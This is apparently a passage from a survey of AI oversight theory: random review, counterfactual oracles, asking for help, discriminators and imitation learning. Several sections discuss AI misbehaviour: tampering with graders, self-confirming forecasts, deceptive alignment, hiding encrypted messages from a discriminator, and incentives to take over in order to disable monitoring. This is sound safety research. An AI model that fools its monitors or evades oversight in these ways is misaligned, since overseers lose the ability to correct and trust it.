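Whether 99 failures matter depends on how much harm each one does. Ninety-nine overpriced boxes of paper are a nuisance, and the system can learn from the hundredth. Christiano later defined such situations in the post *low stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if nobody cares much about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The definition also requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or take control away from people.

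The formal version has three quantities. The most that any one decision can change the outcome is ρ, on the assumption that the system behaves well afterwards. The delay k is the number of decisions the system makes before it has trained on the latest data. T is the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system to lose no more than a constant times

ρk√T

compared with a system that does what people want throughout. If the purchasing office retrains every week, k is about 10,000. If no order can cost more than $100 extra, ρk is $1 million, which is the most the office can lose before the system catches up. Retraining every night would cut it to $200,000. Because of the square root, running the system four times as long only doubles the allowed loss, so the loss per decision halves.

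Christiano points out gaps in his argument that training can reach this goal. The usual proof works only for convex losses, roughly those with a single valley, and the losses of neural networks aren't convex. He expects something similar to hold for networks anyway. He also assumes a good measure of each decision's value, though he notes that this value may not be known for years.

Low-stakes decisions can also be harmful in combination. Christiano imagines a world where every big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could still do enormous damage there if people didn't understand the pieces. In the office, a system could steer most of the company's spending to one supplier through thousands of small orders, each of which the manager would approve. The failure rate would be zero by her judgement, so no sampling rate would help her.

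Sampling at rate p stops a single ruinous decision with probability p. At a 1% rate, an order that would bankrupt the company has a 99% chance of going ahead. Even a severe penalty in training doesn't stop that order, since the penalty applies only if somebody reviews it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper on when AI agents should decline to act, lists deleted records, submitted forms, sent messages and financial transactions among the actions an agent may be unable to undo. It adds that an early mistake can limit later corrections, so the harm includes everything that follows from it.

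A company can deal with some of this by reviewing high-stakes decisions more often. It might review every order above $50,000, one in ten between $5,000 and $50,000, and one in a thousand below that. The equality between reviewed and unreviewed cases still holds within each price band, and the company can recover the overall average by weighting the bands. But it must know in advance which decisions are dangerous. A $40 USB stick from an unknown seller could carry malware that costs the company far more than the forty laptops.

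### Labels the system cannot influence

Equal distributions don't guarantee that the overseer's answers are good, because a proposal she reads first may sway her. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) connects Christiano's scheme with Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, which deals with this problem directly. An oracle here is an AI that only answers questions. A counterfactual oracle trains only on episodes in which nobody sees its answer, where an episode is one question with its answer and score.

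The proposal is meant to prevent self-confirming predictions. Suppose an oracle forecasts that a supplier will fail, the supplier's customers read the forecast and leave, and the supplier fails. The forecast scores perfectly, although the supplier would have survived without it. An oracle trained on such scores could learn to make forecasts that come true because people act on them.

According to Wei Dai, the machine-learning version has three essential features. First, people produce the correct answer, or label, without any influence from the oracle's output, which stays isolated until the score is computed. They may otherwise study the question as much as they like. Second, the oracle never stops learning, so it can adjust when conditions change. Third, the training episodes are selected at random.

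Of Christiano's two versions, only the imitation version has such independent labels, because in the approval version the manager gives the score in response to the proposal.

Meeting halfway weakens the independence, however, because the discriminator has trained on the system's past proposals, so the system's earlier behaviour affects the manager's later answers even though the current proposal doesn't. Dai also had in mind a much simpler grader than a discriminator, which only measures the distance between the oracle's answer and the label.

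He listed further problems that independent labels don't solve. An oracle may behave badly, even maliciously, while it is still adjusting to new conditions. It may predict that a hostile government or another AI will take over its training data, and start giving answers that suit the future owner. If it can't predict a person exactly, it may settle on an approximation that resembles a person with different values.

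### Tampering, later episodes and other oracles

Dai first wrote that reward hacking "can't happen" if a secure automated grader is the only thing that sees the output. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that the grader is a physical system in the same world as the oracle. In the office, the proposal might sit in a file until the manager's answer arrives and a program compares the two. A sufficiently capable AI could alter the file, the program or the manager's answer. Turner thought making the grader hard to hack was no different from locking up an AI that is still looking for ways to do harm.

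Dai asked whether the risk was at least much smaller than when people write the label after reading the output. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks, won't optimise for hacking the grader. If a trained model hacks it anyway, he would treat that as a failure of inner alignment. Inner alignment means that the trained model pursues the goal that training rewards, not another goal that happened to earn the same score.

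Suppose one model tries to be close to the manager's answer, and another tries to make the grading program report a small distance. As long as neither gets a chance to tamper, they behave identically, so ordinary training can't tell them apart. Wei Dai at first thought that a method for getting the first model would answer Turner completely. He then noticed that the first model also has a reason to tamper, since it can get closer to the manager's answer by changing her answer, and he added a note to his original claim saying he had changed his mind. The office needs a model that tries to match the manager's answer while acting as if it had no influence over her, even when it does. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and wondered whether training could produce one.

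A commenter called Ofer suggested that a system might sacrifice its score in one episode to do better in later ones. He described a training method that leaves a model unchanged when it succeeds and replaces its settings with random ones when it fails. If it runs long enough, this method keeps whichever model ensures its own success in all future episodes, by whatever means.

Dai pointed out that gradient descent works differently. Suppose a proposal loses the system one point today but gains it five next week by making the manager easier to predict. The adjustment after today's episode reflects only the lost point, so training pushes the system away from such proposals. Ofer agreed and limited his argument to methods such as evolutionary algorithms, which keep the models that survive. Christiano added that most training algorithms in use are known to converge, at least roughly, on good performance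 within each episode.

That settles what the training rewards, but not necessarily what the resulting model does. Evan Hubinger, also an AI safety researcher, argued that models that care about later episodes might be easier for training to find. The boundary between episodes is artificial, and a model that plans ahead within an episode may well keep planning past its end. Dai doubted that this applied to an oracle that answers one question at a time, because training should keep reducing any concern for the future that lowers its current score. He still recommended work on inner alignment in general, because it can fail in too many ways to block each one separately. Nobody in the exchange reported an experiment.

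A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post raised another problem, which can arise even if no single oracle schemes. Suppose two companies each use an oracle to forecast the same market, and each independently hides a random 1% of its forecasts. When the first company hides a forecast, the second company's forecast is still public 99% of the time and can move the market. The first oracle then learns from a price that the second influenced, and vice versa. If the oracles think alike, they may learn to make the self-confirming forecasts that hiding was supposed to prevent. The companies could avoid this by sharing one random draw, so that all forecasts on a question are hidden together. Dai vaguely agreed and asked for a specific example, but the commenter offered little beyond several groups predicting the stock market.

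### Asking for help when uncertain

Random sampling uses most of the overseer's time on routine cases and catches dangerous ones only by chance. A system could instead ask for help before it acts, whenever it isn't sure what the overseer would do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives the most general result on this approach. Earlier theory of imitation assumed that the world restarts after each attempt, as a video game does. In this paper the world never restarts, so neither the imitator nor the people it deals with can start over after a mistake.

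The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, the person it imitates, and gives each model a prior weight based on how plausible it is. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator shifts weight toward the models that predicted her action. For each decision, the imitator then does the following.

1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it. The constant α is small, and a smaller α keeps more models.
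2. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives.
3. It acts with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to act.

Suppose two models of the purchasing manager remain. One gives a 70% chance of approval, 20% of a second quote and 10% of refusal, and the other gives 50%, 40% and 10%. The system takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, which are 50%, 20% and 10%. These add up to 80%, so it asks the manager the other 20% of the time. If both models agreed, it would never ask. As long as one of the two models is correct, the system by itself never chooses an action more often than she would. An action she would never take has probability zero in the correct model, so the system never takes it by itself.

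Cohen and colleagues need one main assumption, called realizability: the true demonstrator must be somewhere on the list. Write w for her prior weight. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the correct model then stays among the kept ones forever. If α is a hundredth of w, that is 99%. They also bound how much the imitator asks. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and A is the number of possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

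A × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

Because the sum is finite, the probability of asking must shrink towards zero, although the total number of questions may be infinite. As this probability shrinks, the imitator's behaviour converges on the demonstrator's.

Their final theorem covers disasters. If an event would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, it is also unlikely with the imitator in charge, apart from the small chance that the correct model drops off the list. This holds however bad the event is. But the theorem assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it, which would be false if, for example, a supplier gave better terms to human buyers. The guarantee is also weak. Once an event is rare enough, squaring its probability under the demonstrator, say from one in a billion to one in a billion billion, lowers the bound for the imitator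 only about eightfold.

The paper includes a small simulation in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations stop suiting them. The imitator considers 3¹², or 531,441, models of the agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. Many steps required no recommendation, and the models included the true agent by construction. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's upper limit for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The method can evidently do far better in practice than its guarantee, but the guarantee doesn't account for that usefulness.

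Computation is the larger obstacle. The imitator must update a weight for every model on its list. This is feasible for half a million simple models of a travel agent, whose twelve features can be handled separately. For a list of all programs that run in time proportional to the length of their input, the imitator is computable in principle, but the number of programs doubles with each additional bit of program length. Each additional bit also halves the prior weight, and since α must stay below w, this multiplies the limit on asking by about sixteen. The researchers regard this dependence as a weakness, and they admit that realizability is often unrealistic because no computer model of a person is exactly right.

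Random review can measure a system's average performance and expose mistakes that it makes with confidence. Questions that the system asks when it is uncertain can't expose those mistakes, and the answers are a poor guide to average performance because they concern the cases it finds hard. A company could use both methods, and some more recent theory combines them.

### Learning safely without trying everything

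Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, dropped the list of weighted models and asked when a learner can avoid irreparable mistakes. Ordinary learning theory requires only that the average error go to zero, but here the total risk has to go to zero. A system with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per decision has a 63% chance of causing at least one over a million decisions.

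The first result is that, in the worst case, a system either keeps asking its mentor, the person it can turn to for help, at an undiminished rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. This is true even if the mentor herself would always avoid one. The second result is that if the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a known class that is learnable by ordinary standards, a system can make both its rate of asking and the total risk beyond the mentor's own go to zero as the number of decisions grows.

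Both results assume local generalisation, which means that advice for one situation remains nearly as good in a similar one. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should usually hold for a 3.1 mm spot.

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to systems that must also do their job well. A default learner, which trains on randomly sampled answers, suggests an action. The system takes that action if it finds a sufficiently similar earlier situation in which the mentor recommended it. Otherwise it asks her and does as she says. In the version the paper spells out in full, the system also keeps asking her at random, in familiar and unfamiliar situations alike. Random sampling thus corrects the system's ordinary behavior, and the check for unfamiliar situations guards against disasters.

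The drawback is the number of questions. If n numbers describe a situation, the number of questions over T decisions grows in proportion to T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constant factors, a million decisions would require about 32,000 questions for n = 1. For n = 10, which is few for a purchase order, they would require about 534,000, so the manager would answer more than half of all requests. The system starts with no data, and the paper suggests that past examples could reduce the number of questions considerably. The paper also assumes that the system can measure similarity perfectly, which nobody knows how to do for real situations. The researchers say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

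*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) has a similar guarantee for an agent that pursues rewards and can therefore outdo a pure imitator. The agent hands control to a trusted mentor when it is too uncertain about the consequences of its plans. In the long run, it does about as well per decision as its best mentor. Its own planning also never causes any given low-complexity event (one with a short description) before a mentor has caused it. For example, the agent won't empty the company's account if no purchasing manager has ever done so. But the agent reasons over a universal prior, a weighting of all computable worlds, and the paper leaves for future work a version that a computer could run.

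*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) is closer to practice. It argues that an agent's own uncertainty is the wrong trigger for requesting human help. A purchasing system may be unsure about a supplier that the manager knows nothing about either, so asking her wastes her time. It may also be fairly sure about a case that she would decide better. The method therefore estimates whether her help would substantially improve the result, and requests it when the estimate is above a threshold. The threshold is set to limit the cases in which the agent should have asked but didn't. The estimate improves during use, which reduces unnecessary requests while keeping that limit.

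## Theory: what a system learns by imitating people against a discriminator

Random review determines which decisions the overseer sees. What the system learns from them depends on how the discriminator compares the system's proposals with her reference actions. If the discriminator were perfect and the system could produce any behaviour, the system would learn to choose each action exactly as often as she does. But when the system can't do what she does, the closest match to her behaviour may be a bad way to do the job.

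### The best possible discriminator

Suppose the discriminator sees one action at a time, half of them from the human and half from the system, and outputs the probability that the human chose it. Write p_human(x) and p_system(x) for the probabilities that each chooses action x in a given situation. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proved that the best possible discriminator outputs

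D(x) = p_human(x) / (p_human(x) + p_system(x)).

In the purchasing office, the manager asked for a second quote from new suppliers 90% of the time and the system 40% of the time. The best discriminator therefore assigns a probability of 0.9/1.3, or 69%, that such a request came from the manager. For an approval, the probability is 0.1/0.7, or 14%. If the manager and the system made each decision at the same rate, the probability would always be 50%.

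Training against this discriminator reduces a divergence, a number that measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)).

It is zero only when p and q are identical, and infinite if p ever produces something that q never does. As *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) points out, swapping p and q changes the result. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

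JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m).

Its highest value is ln 2, about 0.69, for two parties that never do the same thing.

In the game that Goodfellow and colleagues analysed, the discriminator earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true source. Over one human action and one system action, the best discriminator expects to earn

−ln 4 + 2 JS(p_human, p_system).

The system is trained to minimize this divergence, which is smallest only when the system matches the human exactly. In the office example, the divergence is about 0.15 when the system asks for second quotes 40% of the time, and zero when it asks 90% of the time, as the human does.

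Other payoffs lead to other divergences, and *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (2020) reviews a family of them. Christiano's scheme scores each guess +1 or −1, so only accuracy counts. A judge who sees one action at a time can reach an accuracy of at most ½ + ½ TV, where TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. In the office example, TV is 0.5, which again gives an accuracy of 75%.

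The proof that training reaches a perfect match assumes that both models can represent anything and that the discriminator is optimal before each update to the generator. According to *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), convergence also depends on adjusting the behaviour of both models directly, whereas real training adjusts a network's parameters. In their experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues trained the discriminator for only one step per generator step. Training it to completion each time would have taken too much computation and, with limited data, would have led it to memorise the examples.

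*Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) shows that a system trained against an imperfect discriminator minimises only a lower bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, with no guarantee that the divergence itself falls. If the discriminator in the purchasing office starts guessing at random, the system may have learned the manager's habits, or the discriminator may have missed a difference. With twenty reviewed cases a day, the second explanation would be hard to rule out.

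A discriminator that is too strong relative to the system also causes problems. Early in training it may reject everything the system does with near certainty, so small improvements barely change the score. Goodfellow and colleagues addressed this by giving the generator an objective that provides a stronger signal at that stage. Christiano concluded from the early experiments that the two models need to stay roughly equal in strength.

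### Matching an expert's averages

A guarantee for whole courses of action came ten years earlier, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004). Abbeel and Ng wanted to teach tasks such as highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, distance from other cars and many other things but can't say exactly how much weight each one gets. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of k known features, each between 0 and 1, with unknown weights w whose absolute values add up to at most 1.

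For each policy π, let μ(π) be the list of expected feature totals over a run, with later steps discounted by a factor γ. The policy's total reward is then w · μ(π), the weighted sum of those totals. A learner whose totals match the expert's gets the same reward as the expert whatever the weights w are, so the algorithm looks for such a match.

1. Pick any policy and calculate its feature totals.
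2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin. The weight vector may have a length of at most 1.
3. Stop if the margin is no more than a chosen tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy with these weights as the reward.
5. Calculate the new policy's feature totals.
6. Add it to the collection and return to step 2.

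Step 2 plays the discriminator's part and step 4 the system's.

Suppose the purchasing office records two features for each request: whether a new supplier's order led to a request for a second quote, and whether the employee got a reply the same day. Each request is a separate run. The manager's averages are 0.9 and 0.6, and the system's first policy has averages of 0.4 and 0.9. The largest margin is 0.58, with weights that reward second quotes and penalise same-day replies. The best policy for that reward always asks for a second quote and never replies the same day, so its averages are 1 and 0. In the next round, the largest margin is 0.25, with weights that reward both features, and the best policy does both every time. With that policy added, no weights separate the manager from all three policies, and the algorithm stops.

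The algorithm returns the whole collection. A person can test the policies and choose one, or the system can draw one at random for each run. In the office example, drawing the first policy 17% of the time, the second 38% and the third 45% gives averages of 0.9 and 0.6, the same as the manager's.

If the totals of the final mix lie within a distance ε of the expert's, then for all allowed weights

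|w · μ(system) − w · μ(expert)| ≤ ε.

The learner therefore does about as well as the expert under every reward that is linear in the features, even though the algorithm never identifies the expert's reward. Abbeel and Ng also proved that, for a fixed discount factor, the algorithm stops within a number of rounds roughly proportional to k/ε². If the true reward includes something the features omit, the learner's shortfall grows at most in proportion to the largest value of the missing part.

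The expert's totals have to come from demonstrations. To succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

of them. With two features, one-step runs (γ = 0), a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that is about 1,750, or almost ninety working days of reviews at twenty a day. With ten features it is about 12,000, or 600 working days. The formula covers the worst case, so fewer may do.

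In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano notes that such a learner never outperforms the expert and copies every quirk that a linear rule can measure. This applies to the mix of policies, which has to match the expert in both directions. A person who tests the individual policies by hand might find one that is better than the expert.

The match also holds only for the recorded features. The manager asks for second quotes when an order looks doubtful, while the mix draws one of three crude rules at random. Their averages agree because neither feature records which orders were doubtful. A neural network discriminator could detect this difference without anyone naming the feature, but using one carries no comparable guarantee.

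### When the closest match is to fail

Christiano's *Against mimicry* describes how imitation can go wrong when the learner can't reproduce what the expert does. In his example, a person stacks blocks in about three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. The other 5% of the time, the pile collapses. A robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds. It can fail in almost exactly the way the person does. The robot would be useful if it always stacked the blocks slowly, but Christiano pointed out that by many natural standards the best imitation is a robot that always fails.

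We treat the robot's failures as identical to the person's and let f be the share of attempts in which the robot fails. In its other attempts, the robot stacks slowly, which the person never does.

| Share of attempts in which the robot fails (f) | 0% | 5% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(robot ‖ human) | infinite | infinite | infinite | 3.00 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.693 | 0.658 | 0.609 | 0.593 |
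| Judge's best accuracy, seeing one attempt at a time | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Judge's best accuracy, seeing both attempts together | 100% | 99.9% | 98.8% | 97.5% |

The KL divergence is infinite if the robot has any chance of stacking slowly. If the robot always fails, the divergence is ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0. The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite but falls steadily as the robot fails more often.

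Accuracy is less decisive when the judge sees one attempt at a time. As long as the robot fails at least 5% of the time, the judge does best by attributing fast stacks to the person and everything else to the robot. The judge's only mistakes are then the person's failures, which make up 2.5% of all attempts. The judge is therefore equally accurate against a robot that fails 5% of the time and one that always fails, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer either robot.

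Christiano's later scheme shows the discriminator both actions together, which brings back the preference for failure. The discriminator then has to guess only when both attempts fail, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.025f. With payoffs of +1 and −1, the robot expects −1 if it always stacks slowly and −0.95 if it always fails, so its only incentive, though small, is to give up on stacking the blocks.

In a discussion under his post *Just Imitate Humans?*, Michael Cohen replied that a good predictor minimises the KL divergence in the other direction, from the human to the imitator. In his view, it would learn to do everything the person does that it can learn, and failures like the robot's would come from too little data or a poor approximation. But reversing the direction doesn't fix this robot's behaviour. KL(human ‖ robot) is infinite whatever the robot does, because it never stacks quickly. Even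 if it had a tiny fixed chance of stacking quickly, which would make the divergence finite, it would minimise the divergence by failing on all its remaining attempts, since the person never stacks slowly.

A more practical answer is to have the person operate the robot by remote control, so that she can do only what its body can do. Christiano thought this dealt with the difference in bodies. But the robot might still be unable to learn how she uses the controls, because it has too little data or too small a network. Similarly, the manager in the office could work through the system's own software and still notice patterns in a supplier's accounts that the system never learns to detect.

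### How meeting halfway changes the answer

Meeting halfway changes the human's behaviour instead of the divergence. The person with the blocks sees that the discriminator can identify her by her speed, so she slows down to ten seconds. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* also requires the overseer always to perform the task, so she rebuilds any pile that collapses. Against these demonstrations, a robot that always stacks slowly has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of zero and a robot that always fails has the maximum, 0.693, so the training signal now favours the robot that people want.

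The video game in which only the human can reliably collect stars works the same way. Suppose the two features are the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of stars collected. On average, the human scores 0.8 and collects 50% of the stars. The AI player can also score 0.8 if it ignores the stars. If it chases them, it scores 0.1 and collects 5% of them.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm might start with a poor player at 0.1 and 0. It first finds weights that reward both features, and training produces the good player at 0.8 and 0. The human now differs from the good player only in collecting stars, so the next weights reward stars alone, and the new policy tries to collect them. The margin then stays at about 0.5 however long the algorithm runs. The good player is still in the collection, but a developer who kept only the latest policy might get one that scores 0.1. If the human stops collecting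 stars, her averages become 0.8 and 0, the good player matches them, and the algorithm can stop.

Christiano's definition of the "intersection" of the overseer's and the system's abilities says when this can succeed. The overseer and the system can jointly achieve a task if the discriminator cannot learn to divide the ways of achieving it into two sets, H and A, such that

- the overseer cannot learn to achieve the task by any way in A, and
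- the system cannot learn to achieve it by any way in H.

Under this definition, a task within the intersection should be learnable. If training settled down while the system still failed, the discriminator could tell the system from the overseer, because the overseer always succeeds and Christiano assumes that the discriminator can tell success from failure. It would then classify some ways of doing the task as human and others as the system's, and neither the overseer nor the system would have found a way that it classifies as the other's. The definition rules out exactly this division.

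The intersection can be much smaller than either party's abilities. In Christiano's example, one party can move only by walking and the other only by crawling. Both can cross a room, but their intersection can't move at all. Similarly, if a manager could judge suppliers only by talking to people, and the system only by comparing thousands of past invoices, their intersection couldn't judge suppliers.

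However, the intersection also depends on what information the discriminator receives. If it received only the final positions of the walker and the crawler, it could not tell them apart, and the task would be achievable. Developers could therefore enlarge the intersection by hiding irrelevant clues, such as the manager's typing errors or how long she took. But if they hid too much, the discriminator could not tell success from failure, and the argument would fail at its first step. A discriminator given only final positions would also miss any furniture the crawler broke on its way.

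The intersection excludes tasks the overseer can't do herself and tasks the system could do well only by its own methods. Christiano thought the main problem with imitation was that copying a person is often harder than reaching the same goal by other means. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues) gives the example of designing a new type of jet engine. To imitate an engineer, a system might need a detailed psychological model of her, which could be significantly harder to learn than engineering.

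The overseer's part is harder because she has to find a method that is both good and machine-like. For movements she can't adjust by hand, Christiano suggests letting a program search for a path close to hers that the discriminator misclassifies as the system's. He also observes that researchers already accommodate their systems' limits informally, by choosing tasks that current systems can do with methods they can imitate. The formal procedure may have no practical advantage over this, but it lets people examine in advance what happens when systems become stronger and human time becomes more expensive.

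Cohen thought the proposal came closer to the worst of both worlds, or at least did no better than plain imitation. He has a point when the system can learn to do everything the overseer does, because she then gives up good methods without gaining anything. The block-stacking robot can't learn to do everything its overseer does, so plain imitation teaches it to fail.

### Would an imitator do what no person would do?

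Christiano thought the main safety advantage of a system that copies its user was that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". His own example shows that training doesn't guarantee this. A more modest claim about extreme behaviour has survived. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. They conclude that a system that took control and let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation of anyone, and easy to distinguish from a person. Since training pushes an imitator to become indistinguishable from people, they think anyone who predicts such an outcome needs a rigorous argument, and they find fault with six existing ones.

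Their case depends on what counts as good imitation, because a system that differs little from people on average can still cause rare disasters. Suppose the best possible judge, seeing one decision at a time, can tell the purchasing system from the manager with only 50.1% accuracy. The total variation distance is then 0.2%, so at 2,000 requests a day the system could still take four actions a day that she would never take. A finite KL(system ‖ human) would rule out anything she has no chance of doing. But if she has a one-in-a-billion chance of emptying the company's account, a divergence of just 0.1 per decision would still let the system have about a 0.7% chance of emptying it. To exclude catastrophes, the imitation has to be accurate for each kind of dangerous action, including those too rare to affect an average.

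The imitation also has to be accurate in situations that no demonstration covers. Cohen and Hutter's own paper with Bengio and Russell, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), gives a reason to doubt that it will be. The paper studies agents that pursue a reward but are penalised for straying from an imitation of a trusted person, with the difference measured by KL divergence. It assumes a Bayesian imitator, which weighs all the explanations of the person's behaviour that fit the evidence. In a new situation, this imitator has to give a meaningful probability to many actions that the person would never take, because the evidence isn't enough to rule them out. The agent can then take those actions to get more reward without a large penalty.

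This result concerns agents with a reward of their own, and a pure imitator has no reason to seek out those actions. But if it samples actions from its predictions, it will still take some of them. Cohen and colleagues' earlier imitator, which asks for help, avoids most of this danger by giving each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns to it.

The fact that nobody has taken over the world is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody has had the chance to do so at the speed and scale that an AI system might have. Similarly, a purchasing manager may never have embezzled only because an auditor was checking the accounts. Cohen and Hutter's second point, that very few people would want extinction, is stronger because it rests on what people want, but it is much weaker evidence about lesser abuses of power.

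### Learning to plan from people who plan

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, a short post from 2019, the AI researcher David Krueger suggested why an imitator might become dangerous. People make decisions partly by planning, so a flexible model biased toward simple explanations should learn something like a planning process when it imitates them. It probably won't learn exactly the right one, and the planner it learns might have goals that conflict with people's. For example, a person may plan over a limited period, while the model learns to plan without that limit.

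In the office, the manager might plan only to the end of the financial year. A system that learned to plan without an end date could make the same decisions as she does from January to October, then start signing ten-year contracts in November to secure its supplies. Comparing their decisions before November would not have revealed that they planned differently.

The argument holds only if the wrong planner fits the human examples about as well as the right one. Cohen denied this in the discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?*. He argued that if a simple planner of superhuman ability would take over the world in pursuit of nearly any goal, the human data immediately count against it, because the people in the data don't do that. A planner of human ability with a slightly wrong goal might still fit the data, but he thought it would be far less dangerous. Cohen and Hutter add that a predictor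 has to explain all its data, and that a model acting like a person in most contexts and like a perfect planner in a few special ones would be a strangely complicated explanation.

Krueger called this "a very good argument" but had in mind a neural network, which doesn't weigh all explanations at once. Such a network might suddenly learn to plan, and learn only later that people plan over short periods, with rules of thumb and restrictions. In between, there could be a dangerous period in which it plans without those human limits. His argument then depends on the system being able to do serious harm before the data correct it, and no longer on the wrong planner fitting the data in the long run.

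Christiano's scheme is exposed to this because the system's unreviewed proposals are carried out while it learns. A company could reduce the risk by holding back every proposal until the discriminator could no longer tell the system from the manager. That would help during initial training, but not if the system changed suddenly during a later update.

Krueger was uncertain how much the problem mattered. His counterarguments were that small mistakes in imitation may be harmless and that developers could prevent planning by restricting the kinds of model they train. He also noted that if a person bases decisions on information the system lacks, the system might learn a very different solution.

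### Would a discriminator notice?

In the comments on *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, one reader replied to Krueger that if the human is corrigible, the discriminator could detect an imitator that isn't. A corrigible person accepts correction and doesn't resist being overruled, so an imitator that wasn't corrigible would act differently from her. For example, a person working in an AI laboratory could take it over by force but doesn't, and a discriminator wouldn't have to be sophisticated to predict that she wouldn't do so in a new situation either.

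The reader acknowledged that this requires the discriminator to judge correctly in situations it hasn't trained on. Recognizing an attack with weapons should be easy, and recognizing a subtle one should be harder. For subtle plans, the reader suggested a discriminator that is at least as capable as the imitator and can inspect the imitator's internal states. Noticing that a plan is harmful and unlike what the human would do should then be no harder than devising it.

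Taylor and colleagues give an example of why the inspection matters. One system generates pictures of cats, and a discriminator checks that it isn't hiding messages in the least significant bits of the image, which would normally be random. If the system encrypts its messages with a recipient's public key, they look random too, and the discriminator can't detect them without the private key, even if it is more intelligent than the system. A discriminator that sees only the pictures would therefore pass them as perfect imitations. It might catch the message before encryption if it could inspect the system's internals and understand them.

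Krueger replied that he didn't expect people to have such an ideal discriminator by the time they needed it. He was worried about what would happen if they tried to build imitators with ordinary methods in the coming decades. Even if the reader's argument is correct about an ideal discriminator, it may not help an office whose discriminator has learned from a few thousand purchase orders.

The discriminator must also encounter the dangerous behaviour during training. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described deceptive alignment, in which a model with its own goal behaves well during training so that training doesn't change the goal, then pursues it afterwards. Cohen and Hutter give two reasons why this is unlikely in an imitator. First, a planner inside the network has no need to model the outside world, because it has only ever seen its choices affect a short computation that ends with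 a prediction. Second, such a planner would contribute nothing during training except approval of an accurate imitation computed elsewhere in the network. Something simpler could do that, so training should tend to replace the planner. They don't consider this argument conclusive.

Their first reason fits a model that learns from a fixed set of recorded human actions, but it fits Christiano's scheme less well because the system there keeps learning while most of its actions take effect. For example, if the system approves an order on Monday, Tuesday's budget is smaller, so its inputs contain evidence that its choices change the world. Their second reason may still apply, because it doesn't depend on whether the system gets such evidence.

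The discriminator also makes the system's training closer to reinforcement learning, since the system is rewarded for fooling it. Cohen first wrote that the system would have an incentive to take over the world to shut the discriminator off. He then corrected himself, writing that in current adversarial networks the discriminator affects the generator only through updates to the generator's parameters, and that the generator doesn't model the discriminator's output as depending on the state of the world. He added that the incentive might reappear in other designs. A purchasing system that could read about its own reviews and affect the computers that run them would be closer to such a design than an image generator would.

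## Experiments with discriminators trained on human examples

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers only features that a person has listed in advance. In 2016, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon let a neural network find the features instead, in generative adversarial imitation learning. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) describes how the learner acts in a simulator and receives a reward that depends on the discriminator's estimate of how much more often the expert takes a given action in a given situation. The method needs few demonstrations. Chirra and colleagues used ten runs per task from experts that were AI programs and kept only every twentieth step, which makes 500 examples for a simulated walking robot with runs of 1,000 steps.

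Training is unstable because each model's progress changes the other's task, so small design choices have large effects. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the expert, the method's average score on three simple arcade games ranged from 0.32 to 0.85, depending on how the researchers restrained the discriminator. The formula that turns the discriminator's estimate into a reward also matters. Ho and Ermon's formula gives a reward of 0.69 for behaviour that is equally common in the expert and the learner. It still gives 0.13 for behaviour about seven times as common in the learner, which in these games meant nearly random play. An AI-guided search found a formula that gives 0.25 and 0.002 in the same two cases, and it raised the score by 12.5% in the game used for the search. Formulas that gave mostly negative rewards did badly in the arcade games, probably because the learner could avoid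 further negative rewards by ending the game early.

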